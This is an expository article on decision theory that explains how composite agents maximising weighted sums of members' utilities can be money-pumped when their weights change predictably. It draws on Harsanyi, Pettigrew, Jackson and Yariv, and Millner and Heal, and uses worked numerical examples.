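# Money pumps against composite agents whose internal weights change predictably

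## Composite agents, weights and money pumps

In decision theory, a composite agent is an agent that chooses on behalf of several parties by adding up how well each of them would do. A family picking a holiday might work this way, and so might one person who wants both a career and free evenings. The parties are the composite's members. They can be people, motives, or the same person at different times. Each member has a utility function, which scores outcomes with numbers, and each has a weight, the number by which the composite multiplies that member's scores before it adds them. Write uᵢ(x) for member i's score for an outcome x, and wᵢ for that member's weight. The composite then ranks outcomes by

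W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), or W(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) for short,

and takes the available option with the highest W.

A composite agent raises few difficulties while its weights are fixed. But suppose everyone knows that one member will count for less next year. The composite will then want one thing now and another later, and an outsider who knows the schedule might sell it the first and later sell it the reverse. Decision theorists call this a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The outsider is traditionally a bookie who knows nothing relevant that the composite does not. Must a composite with shifting weights accept such offers, and if it does, does that count against its rationality?

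### Why a weighted sum

The best-known reason for adding up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi presented as a result about social welfare in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Without such a reason, adding up may look arbitrary, since a family could instead vote or always side with whoever is worst off.

A lottery is any option with uncertain results. An agent obeys expected utility theory if numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. Four conditions on preferences together guarantee this. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z (transitivity). Mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison does not reverse the preference (independence). However good or bad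 an outcome is, some odds could offset it (continuity).

Suppose that the composite and all its members obey expected utility theory and use the same probabilities, and that the composite is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the composite must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with one fixed set of weights. (The formula may also contain a constant, which doesn't affect any choice.) *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), a paper on artificial agents that serve several people or goals, emphasizes that the weights are the same whatever state the world is in and whatever policy the composite is considering.

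Where does the adding come from? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people and some fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Both of them like bananas best and coconuts least, so let a banana score 1 and a coconut 0 on each person's scale. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry; tails gives both of them a coconut.
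- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut; tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

For Ann the two tosses are the same thing, an even chance of an apple and otherwise a coconut. Bob likewise has an even chance of a strawberry in both. So both are indifferent, and the composite must be indifferent as well. But the composite values a toss at the average of its possible results. If two coconuts score zero for the composite, the averages match only if

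W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

The weights come from the separate terms of the sum. If Ann scores an apple at 0.6, she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise). Bob holds a coconut either way, so the composite must be indifferent too, and W(apple, coconut) must be 0.6 times W(banana, coconut). Ann's weight is W(banana, coconut), the composite's score for giving Ann her best fruit and Bob his worst.

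The theorem depends on the members sharing the same probabilities, and Pitis notes that it fails when each member has its own. The condition about indifference does not guarantee positive weights. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, observes that a composite whose utility is the negative of the sum of its members' utilities would still satisfy it. Getting positive weights requires the stronger condition that the composite prefers an option whenever it is better for at least one member and worse for none.

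The stronger condition introduces the notion of a Pareto-dominated outcome, which is worse for at least one member and better for none than another available outcome. When all weights are positive, as they are in every composite below, a dominated outcome always gets a lower W than the outcome that dominates it, whatever the weights are. Dominated outcomes are therefore a useful test of whether a composite has really lost something in a money pump, because the result does not depend on which member one favors.

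Harsanyi's theorem, though, is about a single ranking. A composite whose weights change has one ranking per date, and each can satisfy every premise on its own. The content of a single ranking usually won't reveal a problem either. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which gives a new proof of the theorem, points out that if the members' preferences are diverse enough, some weighted sum of their utilities will reproduce any expected-utility ranking of the options. Finding any fault in a composite whose weights change therefore requires comparing its rankings at different dates.

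### What a weight can stand for

The size of a weight depends on the units of the member's utility scale. Doubling all of Ann's scores and halving her weight leaves the composite's choices unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this fact to build the weights into the scales, so that their formula needs no separate weights. Saying that Ann's weight fell is therefore meaningful only if her scale stays fixed. Here, each member's scale does stay fixed, because members want the same things by the same amounts throughout and only their weights can change.

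Hänni lists several cases to which Harsanyi's theorem might apply: a family, the European Union acting for its member states, a person acting for their future selves, a person unsure which moral theory is true, and an AI agent acting for a group of humans. The weights do not mean the same thing in every case.

In a family or a union of states, it is natural to read a weight as bargaining power. For example, one partner in a couple may earn most of the money and be due to retire in June. Both may know in March that the lower earner's wishes will count for more by the summer, though neither expects to want anything different.

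For a person who is unsure about morality, a weight is a credence, or degree of confidence in a view. (Hänni warns that the theorem may not apply to some views. It is unclear, for instance, whether a morality of strict duties ranks outcomes in the way the theorem requires.) Credences can also change predictably. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) describes someone who values self-direction and joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always adopt the more conformist values of their workplace. Pettigrew treats this as a change in values, but the same pressure could just as well shift a recruit's confidence from one moral outlook to another.

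A person who changes credences only by learning from evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the change. On the usual principle, called Reflection, one's credence today should equal the average of the credences one expects to have later, so somebody who is certain of dropping from 0.7 to 0.3 should already be at 0.3. A scheduled shift in credence must therefore have some cause other than evidence, such as the canteen talk at the police station. This composite is open to criticism for that reason even if no bookie exploits it, and there is no obvious counterpart to this criticism for the couple.

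A weight can also represent how much a person cares about one of their selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a series of selves with different values, and proposes that whichever self is deciding should maximise a weighted average of the utilities of all past, present and future selves. Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit the idea that it is reasonable to care more about later selves with whom one shares more memories, beliefs, hopes and fears. Weights set this way can change predictably. A student in January has less in common with the self who will sit an exam in June than the same student will have in late May, when they share most of that self's worries, so the student can predict in January that they will come to care more about that self.

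### The classical money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the oldest money pump in 1955, and it does not involve changing weights. Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. A university offers you a full professorship at $5,000. You would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more, so you slip the dean $20 to switch. But you prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, since it carries more prestige for only a little less money, so you pay another $20. You prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, and you pay $20 more to switch back. You now have the original contract and are $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again.

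You were exploited because your preferences were cyclic. You preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson thinks that such arguments can show preferences to be irrational, but only if the victim knows the whole series of offers in advance and the exploiter doesn't rely on private knowledge, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality. Under those conditions the dean's scheme fails as it stands, because a candidate who thinks ahead will make the first switch and then stop. Gustafsson then constructs other sequences of offers that exploit people with cyclic preferences even when they think ahead.

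Groups that decide by majority vote can easily have cyclic preferences. If a third of the voters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A composite that adds up weighted utilities cannot have cyclic preferences on any single date. Because its W assigns each option a single number, its preferences on that date are complete and transitive, and a bookie who had to make all the offers on that date could not money-pump it.

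A composite agent with moving weights has preferences that conflict only between dates. Gustafsson's arguments do not cover this case, because they apply to agents whose preferences stay constant throughout each series of offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats the two kinds of problem separately. Its example closest to the composite is a woman who plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence. Her preferences on any given day are coherent, but they conflict with the ones she had when she made the plan.

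### Decision trees and ways of choosing

Decision theorists draw trees to keep track of choices spread over time. Time runs from left to right. A square marks a point where the agent chooses, the lines leaving it are the agent's options, and the end of each final branch is an outcome.

Pettigrew (2021) gives a small decision tree about social media. At 1 p.m. you choose whether to log on. If you don't, the tree ends. If you do, you choose again at 1:05 whether to log off or stay on for half an hour. At 1 p.m. you prefer five minutes online to none, and none to thirty. But you know that if you log on, by 1:05 you will like thirty minutes best.

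What happens depends on how you treat your own future choices. A naive chooser follows the plan that looks best now without asking whether they will keep to it, so they log on intending to stay five minutes but stay for thirty. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and picks the best option given those predictions, which here means not logging on. They do this by backward induction, working through the tree from right to left. A resolute chooser keeps to a plan they have adopted even where they would have chosen differently without it, so they log on at 1 p.m. and off at 1:05. Only the resolute chooser gets the five minutes that looked best at the start, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to choose that way.

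### The running example

The example below uses a composite with two members, which can hold one of two goods, A or B, at a time. Member 1 values A at 10 and B at 0, and member 2 values A at 0 and B at 10. Each euro the composite pays lowers each member's utility by one unit. The members' weights are (0.7, 0.3) at date 0 and (0.3, 0.7) at date 1, the only two dates. Both the composite and the bookie know this schedule from the start.

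At date 0, the composite agent scores A at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and B at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3. At date 1, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so A scores 3 and B scores 7, and the agent's preference switches from A to B.

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | W at date 0 | W at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| A, one euro poorer | 9 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| B, one euro poorer | −1 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

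Member 1 prefers A on both dates and member 2 prefers B on both dates, so the composite's preference reverses only because the weights change. Neither good Pareto-dominates the other, since moving from A to B helps member 2 and hurts member 1, and a composite could reasonably hold either. But holding A dominates holding A with one euro less, and the composite prefers the former on both dates.

Because the weights add up to 1 at each date, paying a euro always lowers the composite's W by exactly one unit. The two goods differ by four units of W. The composite would therefore pay any amount under four euros to swap B for A at date 0, and again to swap A for B at date 1.

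## The basic pump, and the same loss without a bookie

Suppose the composite in the running example starts with B. At date 0 a bookie offers to swap B for A at a price of three euros. At date 1 the bookie offers to swap A back for B at the same price. The table shows how the composite's position scores at each stage.

| Position | Member 1 | Member 2 | W at date 0 | W at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
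| B, no trades | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| A, three euros poorer | 7 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| B, six euros poorer | −6 | 4 | −3 | 1 |

At date 0 the composite scores keeping B at 3 and buying A at 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−3) = 4, so it buys A. At date 1 its weights have reversed, and keeping A scores only 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × (−3) = 0. Swapping back to B scores 0.3 × (−6) + 0.7 × 4 = 1, so the composite pays a second time.

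The composite now holds the good it started with and has six euros less. If it had turned down both offers, member 1 would have scored 0 instead of −6, and member 2 would have scored 10 instead of 4. Keeping B therefore Pareto-dominates this outcome, and the composite ranks keeping B higher under either date's weights.

The bookie could have charged more. The composite accepts any price below four euros both times, so two sales at €3.99, the highest such price in whole cents, would bring in €7.98. At exactly four euros, the composite would be indifferent and might refuse.

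Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, gives an even simpler version, where you pay a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. Doody calls this diachronic misfortune, meaning a series of actions that leaves you with something worse, by your own lights, than another available series would have. For a composite with changing weights, "by your own lights" could mean by its weights at date 0 or at date 1, but the choice makes no difference here because every member loses.

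The composite can't escape by refusing on principle to pay for swaps if Gustafsson is right that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so must be willing to give up at least a little to get it. In the running example the margin is four units. If the smallest banknote were a five, the composite would refuse to hand one over, but Gustafsson points out that a bookie can also charge a price with some probability. The composite would accept a coin toss for the five-euro note, because that costs it only 2.5 units on average. The bookie might gain nothing from the toss, but can't lose money on it.

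Comparing whole plans doesn't help the composite either. Gustafsson distinguishes naive choice from myopic choice, which means treating each decision as if it were the only one. A myopic composite buys A because A looks better than B. A naive composite compares three plans at date 0: keep B (3), buy A and keep it (4), or buy A and later swap back (−3). It buys A intending to keep it, but at date 1 it compares plans again with its new weights and swaps back. A composite that predicted this might refuse the first trade, though foresight is a less reliable defence than this example suggests.

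### What the pump requires

The pump works only if the composite's ranking of some pair of options flips. If the weights had moved only from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), A would score 6 and B would score 4 at date 1. The composite would still prefer A, so the bookie would have no trade to sell it.

The starting position matters too. A composite that began with A would turn down B at date 0 and pay for it at date 1. It would then have B and up to four euros less, but that is an ordinary purchase, because it never had a chance to hold B for free.

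As with any money pump, the bookie mustn't know more than the composite does. In the running example, both know the same schedule.

Finally, both offers have to come before anyone has used the good, as they clearly do in an example of Pettigrew's. A friend has a spare ticket for *Hamilton* and another for *In the Heights*, both for this evening. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket when you could have had the other one for nothing. By the afternoon you prefer *In the Heights*, and you pay a little more to switch, so you have paid twice and end up with the ticket you could have had for free.

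If *Hamilton* is instead a matinee, you pay for it, watch it, and then pay to see *In the Heights* in the evening. You spend the same money but see two shows.

The same change makes a difference to the composite. Suppose it pays three euros for A, member 1 gets the full 10 units from using A at once, and the composite then pays three euros for B, from which member 2 gets 10 units. After the payments each member has 4. Keeping B throughout would have left member 1 with 0 and member 2 with 10. The trades make member 1 better off and member 2 worse off, so neither outcome dominates the other. At date 0 the composite would have been glad to make them, since by its weights at that date they are worth 4 and keeping B is worth 3. It bought an extra good and was not money-pumped.

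Pettigrew's argument about the tickets works whatever the reason for the change of mind, and he applies it to people who change the weights they put on their past, present and future selves. One of his examples is again a police recruit. A few days into training she gives her current self more weight than her future selves, and so she prefers a future with some autonomy at work. Later she still gives her current self the most weight, but by then that self prefers a future with less autonomy. She has followed the same rule all along, "favour whoever I am now", yet the weight has moved from one self to another and her preference has flipped. A bookie could charge her for both preferences. (Pettigrew denies that this makes her irrational.)

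### One-way and oscillating schedules

How much a bookie can take depends on whether the weights drift in one direction or go back and forth. This is easy to prove for an agent with two members.

Let s be member 1's share of the total weight, so that member 2's share is 1 − s. Let a be the number of units by which member 1 prefers A to B, and let b be the same for member 2, with a negative number if member 2 prefers B. The composite's preference for A over B is then

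D(s) = s·a + (1 − s)·b = b + s(a − b).

This is a straight line in s. If both members prefer A, the line stays above zero and no change of weights can flip the composite's preference. If they disagree, the line crosses zero exactly once, at s = b/(b − a). In the running example, a = 10 and b = −10, so it crosses at s = 0.5. A share that drifts in only one direction can pass that point at most once, so it flips the composite's preference between any given pair at most once.

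It also limits the loss. Suppose that D falls over time, as in the running example, and that the composite starts and finishes with B. Each time it switches to A, it pays at most the value of D on that date. When it later switches back, it pays at most minus the value of D on the later date. (A negative price means that the bookie pays the composite.) Each spell of holding A therefore costs the composite at most the amount by which D fell during that spell. Because the spells don't overlap, the composite can't lose more on this pair than the total fall in D, however many trades the bookie arranges.

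In the running example, D falls from 4 to −4, so the loss cannot exceed eight euros. Spreading the same drift over a hundred dates would not raise that limit. Even if member 1 went from having all the weight to having none, D would fall from 10 to −10, and the loss could not exceed twenty euros.

The limit applies to one pair of goods. A composite with ten separate pairs like A and B could lose up to eight euros on each, provided the members' utilities from the different pairs add together.

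With three members, a drift can flip the same pair more than once even though no weight reverses direction. Suppose member 1 prefers A by 10 units, member 2 prefers B by 10 units and member 3 doesn't care. The weights go from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and then to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), so the first two never rise and the third never falls. But the composite prefers A by one unit, then B by one unit, then A by one unit again, because member 1 lost weight before member 2 did. The total movement in D is still limited, because no weight reverses direction.

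An oscillating schedule has no such limit. Suppose the weights alternate between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), as they might for a couple who take turns having the bigger say each month. The composite pays three euros for A in January, three euros for B in February, and three euros for A again in March. After a year it has B and is thirty-six euros poorer. The bookie can continue as long as the couple have money and value each euro as much as the last. This is close to what the dean did to the professor with cyclic preferences, except that the couple's preferences are orderly in any one month and cycle only because the weights change from month to month.

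### Two rates of exchange

In the running example, the composite favours member 1 at first and member 2 later, but a composite can also lose while favouring the same member throughout. Pettigrew proves this with an example about chocolate, in a discussion of how people discount their own futures. He traces the underlying result to the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 work.

A person decides on Monday, and again on Wednesday, how much chocolate their Friday self and their Saturday self will get. Each self has to eat the chocolate on the day it arrives, and each block adds one unit to that self's utility. On Monday the person values a Saturday block at r = 0.9 of a Friday block, and on Wednesday at only r′ = 0.6. Pettigrew compares such numbers to exchange rates between two currencies. Each is also the ratio of the Saturday self's weight to the Friday self's. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights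 on the Friday and Saturday selves are about (0.53, 0.47) on Monday and (0.625, 0.375) on Wednesday, so the Friday self counts for more on both days.

Write (x, y) for x blocks on Friday and y on Saturday. On Monday, the person can have (1, 1) or (0.46, 1.65).

- (1, 1) scores 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.
- (0.46, 1.65) scores 0.46 + 0.9 × 1.65 = 1.945.

They take (0.46, 1.65). On Wednesday they can keep it or switch to (0.97, 0.85).

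- (0.46, 1.65) now scores 0.46 + 0.6 × 1.65 = 1.45.
- (0.97, 0.85) scores 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.48.

They switch, and end up with less chocolate on both days than the (1, 1) they turned down on Monday.

The person lost chocolate because they gave up more Friday chocolate for each Saturday block on Monday than they got back for each one on Wednesday. On Monday they traded 0.54 blocks on Friday for 0.65 blocks on Saturday, giving up about 0.83 Friday blocks per Saturday block. That looked like a good trade at a rate of 0.9. On Wednesday they traded 0.80 Saturday blocks for 0.51 Friday blocks, getting about 0.64 Friday blocks per Saturday block, which looked like a good trade at a rate of 0.6.

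Pettigrew's recipe works for any two rates with r larger than r′. Pick a small number ε, less than a third of the difference between the rates, and use the three streams

(1, 1), (1 − rr′, 1 + r′ + ε) and (1 − r′ε, 1 + r′ − r + 3ε).

The numbers above use ε = 0.05. The first switch always looks better by rε (0.045) under Monday's scoring, and the second always looks better by r′ε (0.03) under Wednesday's. But compared with (1, 1), the person loses r′ε blocks (0.03) on Friday and r − r′ − 3ε (0.15) on Saturday. As ε approaches 0, the Friday loss disappears and the Saturday loss approaches 0.3, the difference between the two rates. If the rate rises between Monday and Wednesday, the bookie can run the trades in reverse.

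Any change in the rate flips the ranking of some pair, which can be shown more simply by picking a number between the two rates, say 0.75, and comparing 0.75 blocks on Friday with one block on Saturday. The person prefers the Saturday block on Monday, by 0.9 to 0.75, but the Friday chocolate on Wednesday, by 0.75 to 0.6. A bookie could then charge for each swap, as with the theatre tickets. The construction with three streams needs no separate payment, because the person loses chocolate, which both selves care about.

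### Losing without a bookie

The composite can suffer the same loss without a bookie to exploit it. In Doody's example, you are on a game show with two boxes, one containing a skiing holiday and the other a beach holiday. In the first round you put a $50 voucher in a box of your choice, and in the second you take one of the boxes home. You slightly prefer the beach holiday, so you put the voucher in that box. Then you change your mind and take the skiing holiday without the voucher, when you could have had it with the voucher.

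Doody's contestant isn't sure what they will want in the second round, and Doody works out that putting the voucher with the beach holiday makes sense as long as they think a change of mind is no more likely than not. So their loss could be put down to a reasonable bet that went wrong. A composite that knows its weight schedule has no such excuse, and it can lose even when the choices are as simple as these:

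| Date | Weights | Options for members 1 and 2 | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.7, 0.3) | (4, 0) or (0, 8) | 2.8 or 2.4 | (4, 0) |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.7) | (8, 0) or (0, 4) | 2.4 or 2.8 | (0, 4) |

Each pair gives the units of utility that the two members receive, and these add up across dates. The composite's choices give the members (4, 4) in total, whereas the two options it rejected would have given them (8, 8).

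Neither choice looks foolish by itself, because on each date one option is better for member 1 and the other is better for member 2. The waste shows up only in the totals, and neither set of weights would cause it if used on both dates. A composite that used (0.7, 0.3) on both dates would choose (4, 0) and (8, 0), for a total of (12, 0). With (0.3, 0.7) on both dates, it would get (0, 12). Neither total is dominated, though both may seem unfair. Equal weights would give (8, 8), and no fixed pair of positive weights gives (4, 4).

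The composite trades one member's utility for the other's at a different rate on each date. At date 0 it gives up eight units for member 2 to get four for member 1, which is two units of member 2's utility for each unit of member 1's. At date 1 it gives up eight units for member 1 to get four for member 2. For each unit of member 1's utility it now gets only half a unit of member 2's, a quarter of what it gave up at date 0.

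A bookie could collect the difference. Suppose the composite already has (0, 8) at date 0 and (8, 0) coming at date 1, and the bookie can supply and take away whatever the members value. At date 0 the bookie takes eight units from member 2 and gives four to member 1. At date 1 the bookie takes eight units from member 1 and gives four to member 2. The members end up with (4, 4), as before, and the bookie has four units of each kind, which nobody would get without a bookie.

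Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes the same kind of waste in a hospital, where an administrator called Robert spends a fixed budget. In one place he saves two children instead of eight old people, and elsewhere he saves two old people instead of one child. Robert may care more about children than about old people, by any amount. But if he makes the second trade twice, the combined result of his trades is that no more children are saved and four more old people die.

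Another essay, *A fungibility theorem*, presents the general result behind such examples and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. A policy here is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. If you can also choose between policies by lottery, then any policy that isn't Pareto-dominated maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with one fixed set of non-negative weights. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the policy trades one member's utility for another's. Lotteries matter because they add options. Even if (8, 8) had not been available, a coin toss between (12, 0) and (0, 12) would have given each member 6 on average, which is still better for both than 4.

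A commenter on the essay objected that a decision procedure can use different weights for different sets of options and still never pick a dominated option from any of them. That is true, and the composite above is an example. The author replied that the procedure should be judged as a whole, across all the choices you expect it to make. The composite here knows both choices in advance, so it is hard to see why it should judge them separately.

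Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this result, like Harsanyi's theorem, requires the members to assign the same probabilities. The two-choice example involves no uncertainty, so this condition doesn't affect it.

A composite can also change its weights and lose nothing, because the loss depends on which options it is offered. If the composite instead chooses between (4, 0) and (0, 1) at date 0, and between (1, 0) and (0, 4) at date 1, its changing weights again lead it to pick (4, 0) and then (0, 4), for a total of (4, 4). A composite with equal weights on both dates would have made the same choices, and this time no other combination is better for both members. Yudkowsky makes a related point about Robert, whose spending may not exactly fit a single price per life if some options cost more than what is left of his budget.

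## Which changes of weight can be exploited and which cannot

A composite whose weights never change can also lose money to a bookie. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume. They enjoy a given amount equally, but Patience cares more about the future. For every day of waiting, each multiplies a benefit by a discount factor, which is 0.5 for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. Ten units of enjoyment tomorrow are therefore worth five to Constantine today and eight to Patience.

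The couple gives both members equal weight and adds up their scores.

- Ten units today score 10 + 10 = 20, and fifteen units tomorrow score 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. The couple takes the ten.
- Ten units tomorrow score 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13, and fifteen units the day after score 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35. The couple waits for the fifteen.

Now suppose ten units are due tomorrow. Today a bookie offers to replace them with fifteen units on the day after, for a fee of 0.1 units per member. The swap raises the couple's total by 0.35 and the fee lowers it by 0.2, so they agree. Tomorrow they total their values again with equal weights. Ten units at once score 20 and fifteen units a day later score 19.5, so they pay another 0.1 each to swap back. They end up with the original ten units but have each paid two fees, so both are worse off.

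The couple will wait a day for fifteen units instead of taking ten only if their combined discount factor for that day is above 10/15, or about 0.667. Between today and tomorrow, the combined factor is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.65. Between tomorrow and the day after, it is 0.89/1.3, or about 0.685. It keeps rising towards 0.8 for later days because Constantine cares so little about the distant future that Patience's discount factor increasingly determines the combined one. But when tomorrow arrives, the couple will apply 0.65 to the wait until the following day, so they will no longer prefer to wait for the fifteen units, a reversal like that of Pettigrew's chocolate eater.

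Jackson and Yariv prove that a composite with fixed weights is present-biased whenever it gives positive weight to at least two members with different discount factors but the same tastes. Present bias means being less patient about a delay that starts today than about an equal delay that starts later. If a large group contains every discount factor from 0 to 1 in equal numbers, the sum gives a benefit t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people who keep putting things off. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person might behave this way because the person is adding up several motives, each of which is consistent on its own.

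### Why no other way of combining them helps

The couple can't avoid the problem merely by replacing addition with another rule, such as always favouring whichever of them is worse off. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in the published version of the paper, prove that a composite must be time-inconsistent if its members have different discount factors, if it prefers one stream of consumption to another whenever every member does, and if it doesn't simply copy one member.

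The proof starts from an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. A composite that is time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense has to discount the future at one constant rate, just as each member does. The couple would need a single discount factor, and 0.65 looks like a fair compromise. The problem with it appears in a plan that gives them 41 more units today, 130 fewer tomorrow and 100 more the day after.

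- For Constantine it is worth 41 − 0.5 × 130 + 0.25 × 100 = 1.
- For Patience it is worth 41 − 0.8 × 130 + 0.64 × 100 = 1.
- With a discount factor of 0.65 it is worth 41 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −1.25.

Both members want the plan and the composite turns it down. Constantine likes it because he gets more today, and Patience because she gets so much on the third day. Someone with a discount factor in between minds the bad day in the middle more than either of them does. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a plan for any compromise factor, and plans are even easier to find if the composite's factor is higher or lower than every member's. The composite can escape only by adopting one member's factor, and then it has to follow that member's preferences and ignore everybody with a different factor. (The argument needs at least three dates. With only two, averaging the discount factors works.)

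The result matters outside the family, since shareholders, legislators and voters also differ in patience. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), for example, studies a planner who sets a firm's dividends for shareholders with different discount rates. It starts from the premise that even a plain weighted average makes the planner time-inconsistent.

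### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose when they have to combine other people's time preferences. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles acted as "social planners", each making 38 choices between two options for a group of three. The experimenters assigned discount factors to the group members and showed the planner what each option would be worth to each member after discounting. Nobody actually had to wait. After each round the computer paired the subjects at random and paid each according to the other's choice, so planners never decided their own pay.

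In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second a factor of 0.9, while the third got 80 whatever happened.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 units now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 units one period later | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 units after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 units after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

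The first choice was between the top two rows and the second between the bottom two. A planner who considers only the total takes the 105 units in the first choice and the 160 in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did. Over all the pairs of this kind, 75% of the planners were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. The rest were biased toward the future or showed no single pattern. If the subjects had chosen at random, the probability of so many being present-biased would have been around 10⁻²⁸. Jackson and Yariv (2014) report the same proportions in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, the published account of the experiment. They also found that about a third of the planners chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also gave some weight to equality.

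### A hidden assumption

So far it looks as though a composite whose members differ in patience is bound to be exploitable. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that this conclusion depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. They separate three properties:

- Stationarity compares two choices on the same day. If you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when both of them move a day further off.
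- Time invariance means that you rank the options ahead of you in the same way on every date. If you would take ten units over fifteen a day later when asked on Monday, you would do so on Tuesday too.
- Time consistency means that what you plan today for tomorrow is still what you want when tomorrow comes.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. The couple with equal weights is time-invariant, since they combine their preferences in the same way every morning, but their choices are neither stationary nor time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv's theorem in effect shows that no composite can be stationary if it gives weight to members with different discount factors, so such a composite must lack either time invariance or time consistency. Their definition of time consistency includes time invariance, so it rules out a composite that is time-consistent but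 not time-invariant.

Such a composite has to change its weights, and Millner and Heal work out how. Let wᵢ(t) be member i's weight at date t and δᵢ the member's discount factor. Suppose that the composite is comparing two plans at date t that differ only from tomorrow on. Write Vᵢ for the value that member i will put on the rest of the plan when tomorrow comes. Today the member values it at δᵢVᵢ, because it is still a day away. Anything that happens today is the same under both plans and cancels out, so the composite compares the plans by

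Σ wᵢ(t)δᵢVᵢ.

Tomorrow the composite will compare them by

Σ wᵢ(t + 1)Vᵢ.

The two sums always rank the plans the same way if each new weight wᵢ(t + 1) is proportional to wᵢ(t)δᵢ. So each member's weight should shrink by that member's own discount factor every day, after which the composite can scale the weights to add up to 1 again. Starting from date 0, this gives

wᵢ(t) ∝ wᵢ(0) × δᵢᵗ,

where ∝ means "is proportional to". These are the composite's plan weights, the weights it must use at each later date if it is to go on carrying out the plan that was best at the start.

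Millner and Heal claimed that a composite of this kind is time-consistent only if it uses these weights. Ma (2023), in a correction published under the same title, gives a counterexample and shows that the claim holds if all the discount factors differ. The claim can fail when two members have the same tastes and the same discount factor, because the composite can then move weight from one to the other without affecting any choice. Constantine's and Patience's discount factors differ, so their composite is time-consistent if and only if it uses these weights.

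On day 1, the couple's plan weights are 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.385 for Constantine and 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.615 for Patience. With these weights, ten units immediately score 10, and fifteen units a day later score 15 × (0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8) ≈ 10.27. The couple still wants to wait, as they did the day before, so the bookie can't sell them the second swap. Constantine's weight keeps falling and is below 1% by day 10.

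Plan weights change every day, and the bookie can predict them perfectly but can't exploit the changes. A composite with plan weights ranks its remaining options just as it did on day 0, so each trade it accepts takes it to something it would already have ranked on day 0 at least as high as what it gave up. Even if it doesn't foresee the offers, a series of such trades can't lead back to the original good minus a fee, because the composite ranked that lower from the start.

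### Whose weights are changing?

We can also describe the same composite by always measuring its members' utility from day 0, instead of from the current day. Ten units on day 3 then count as 10 × 0.5³ for Constantine, even on day 3 itself, and the plan weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5 forever. Millner and Heal prove that the two descriptions lead to the same choices, since nobody can change what has already happened.

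The couple who start afresh with equal weights each morning also look different on this scale. Restarting the clock on day 1 doubles all of Constantine's scores for the future but multiplies Patience's by only 1.25. Measured from day 0, Constantine's weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.615 on day 1 and is above 0.99 by day 10. So the exploitable couple are the ones whose weights drift, and the drift always favours the less patient partner.

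A composite's weights can count as changed under one measure of its members' utility and unchanged under another, but the choice of measure doesn't affect whether a bookie can take the composite's money. This is a good reason not to treat change itself as the fault.

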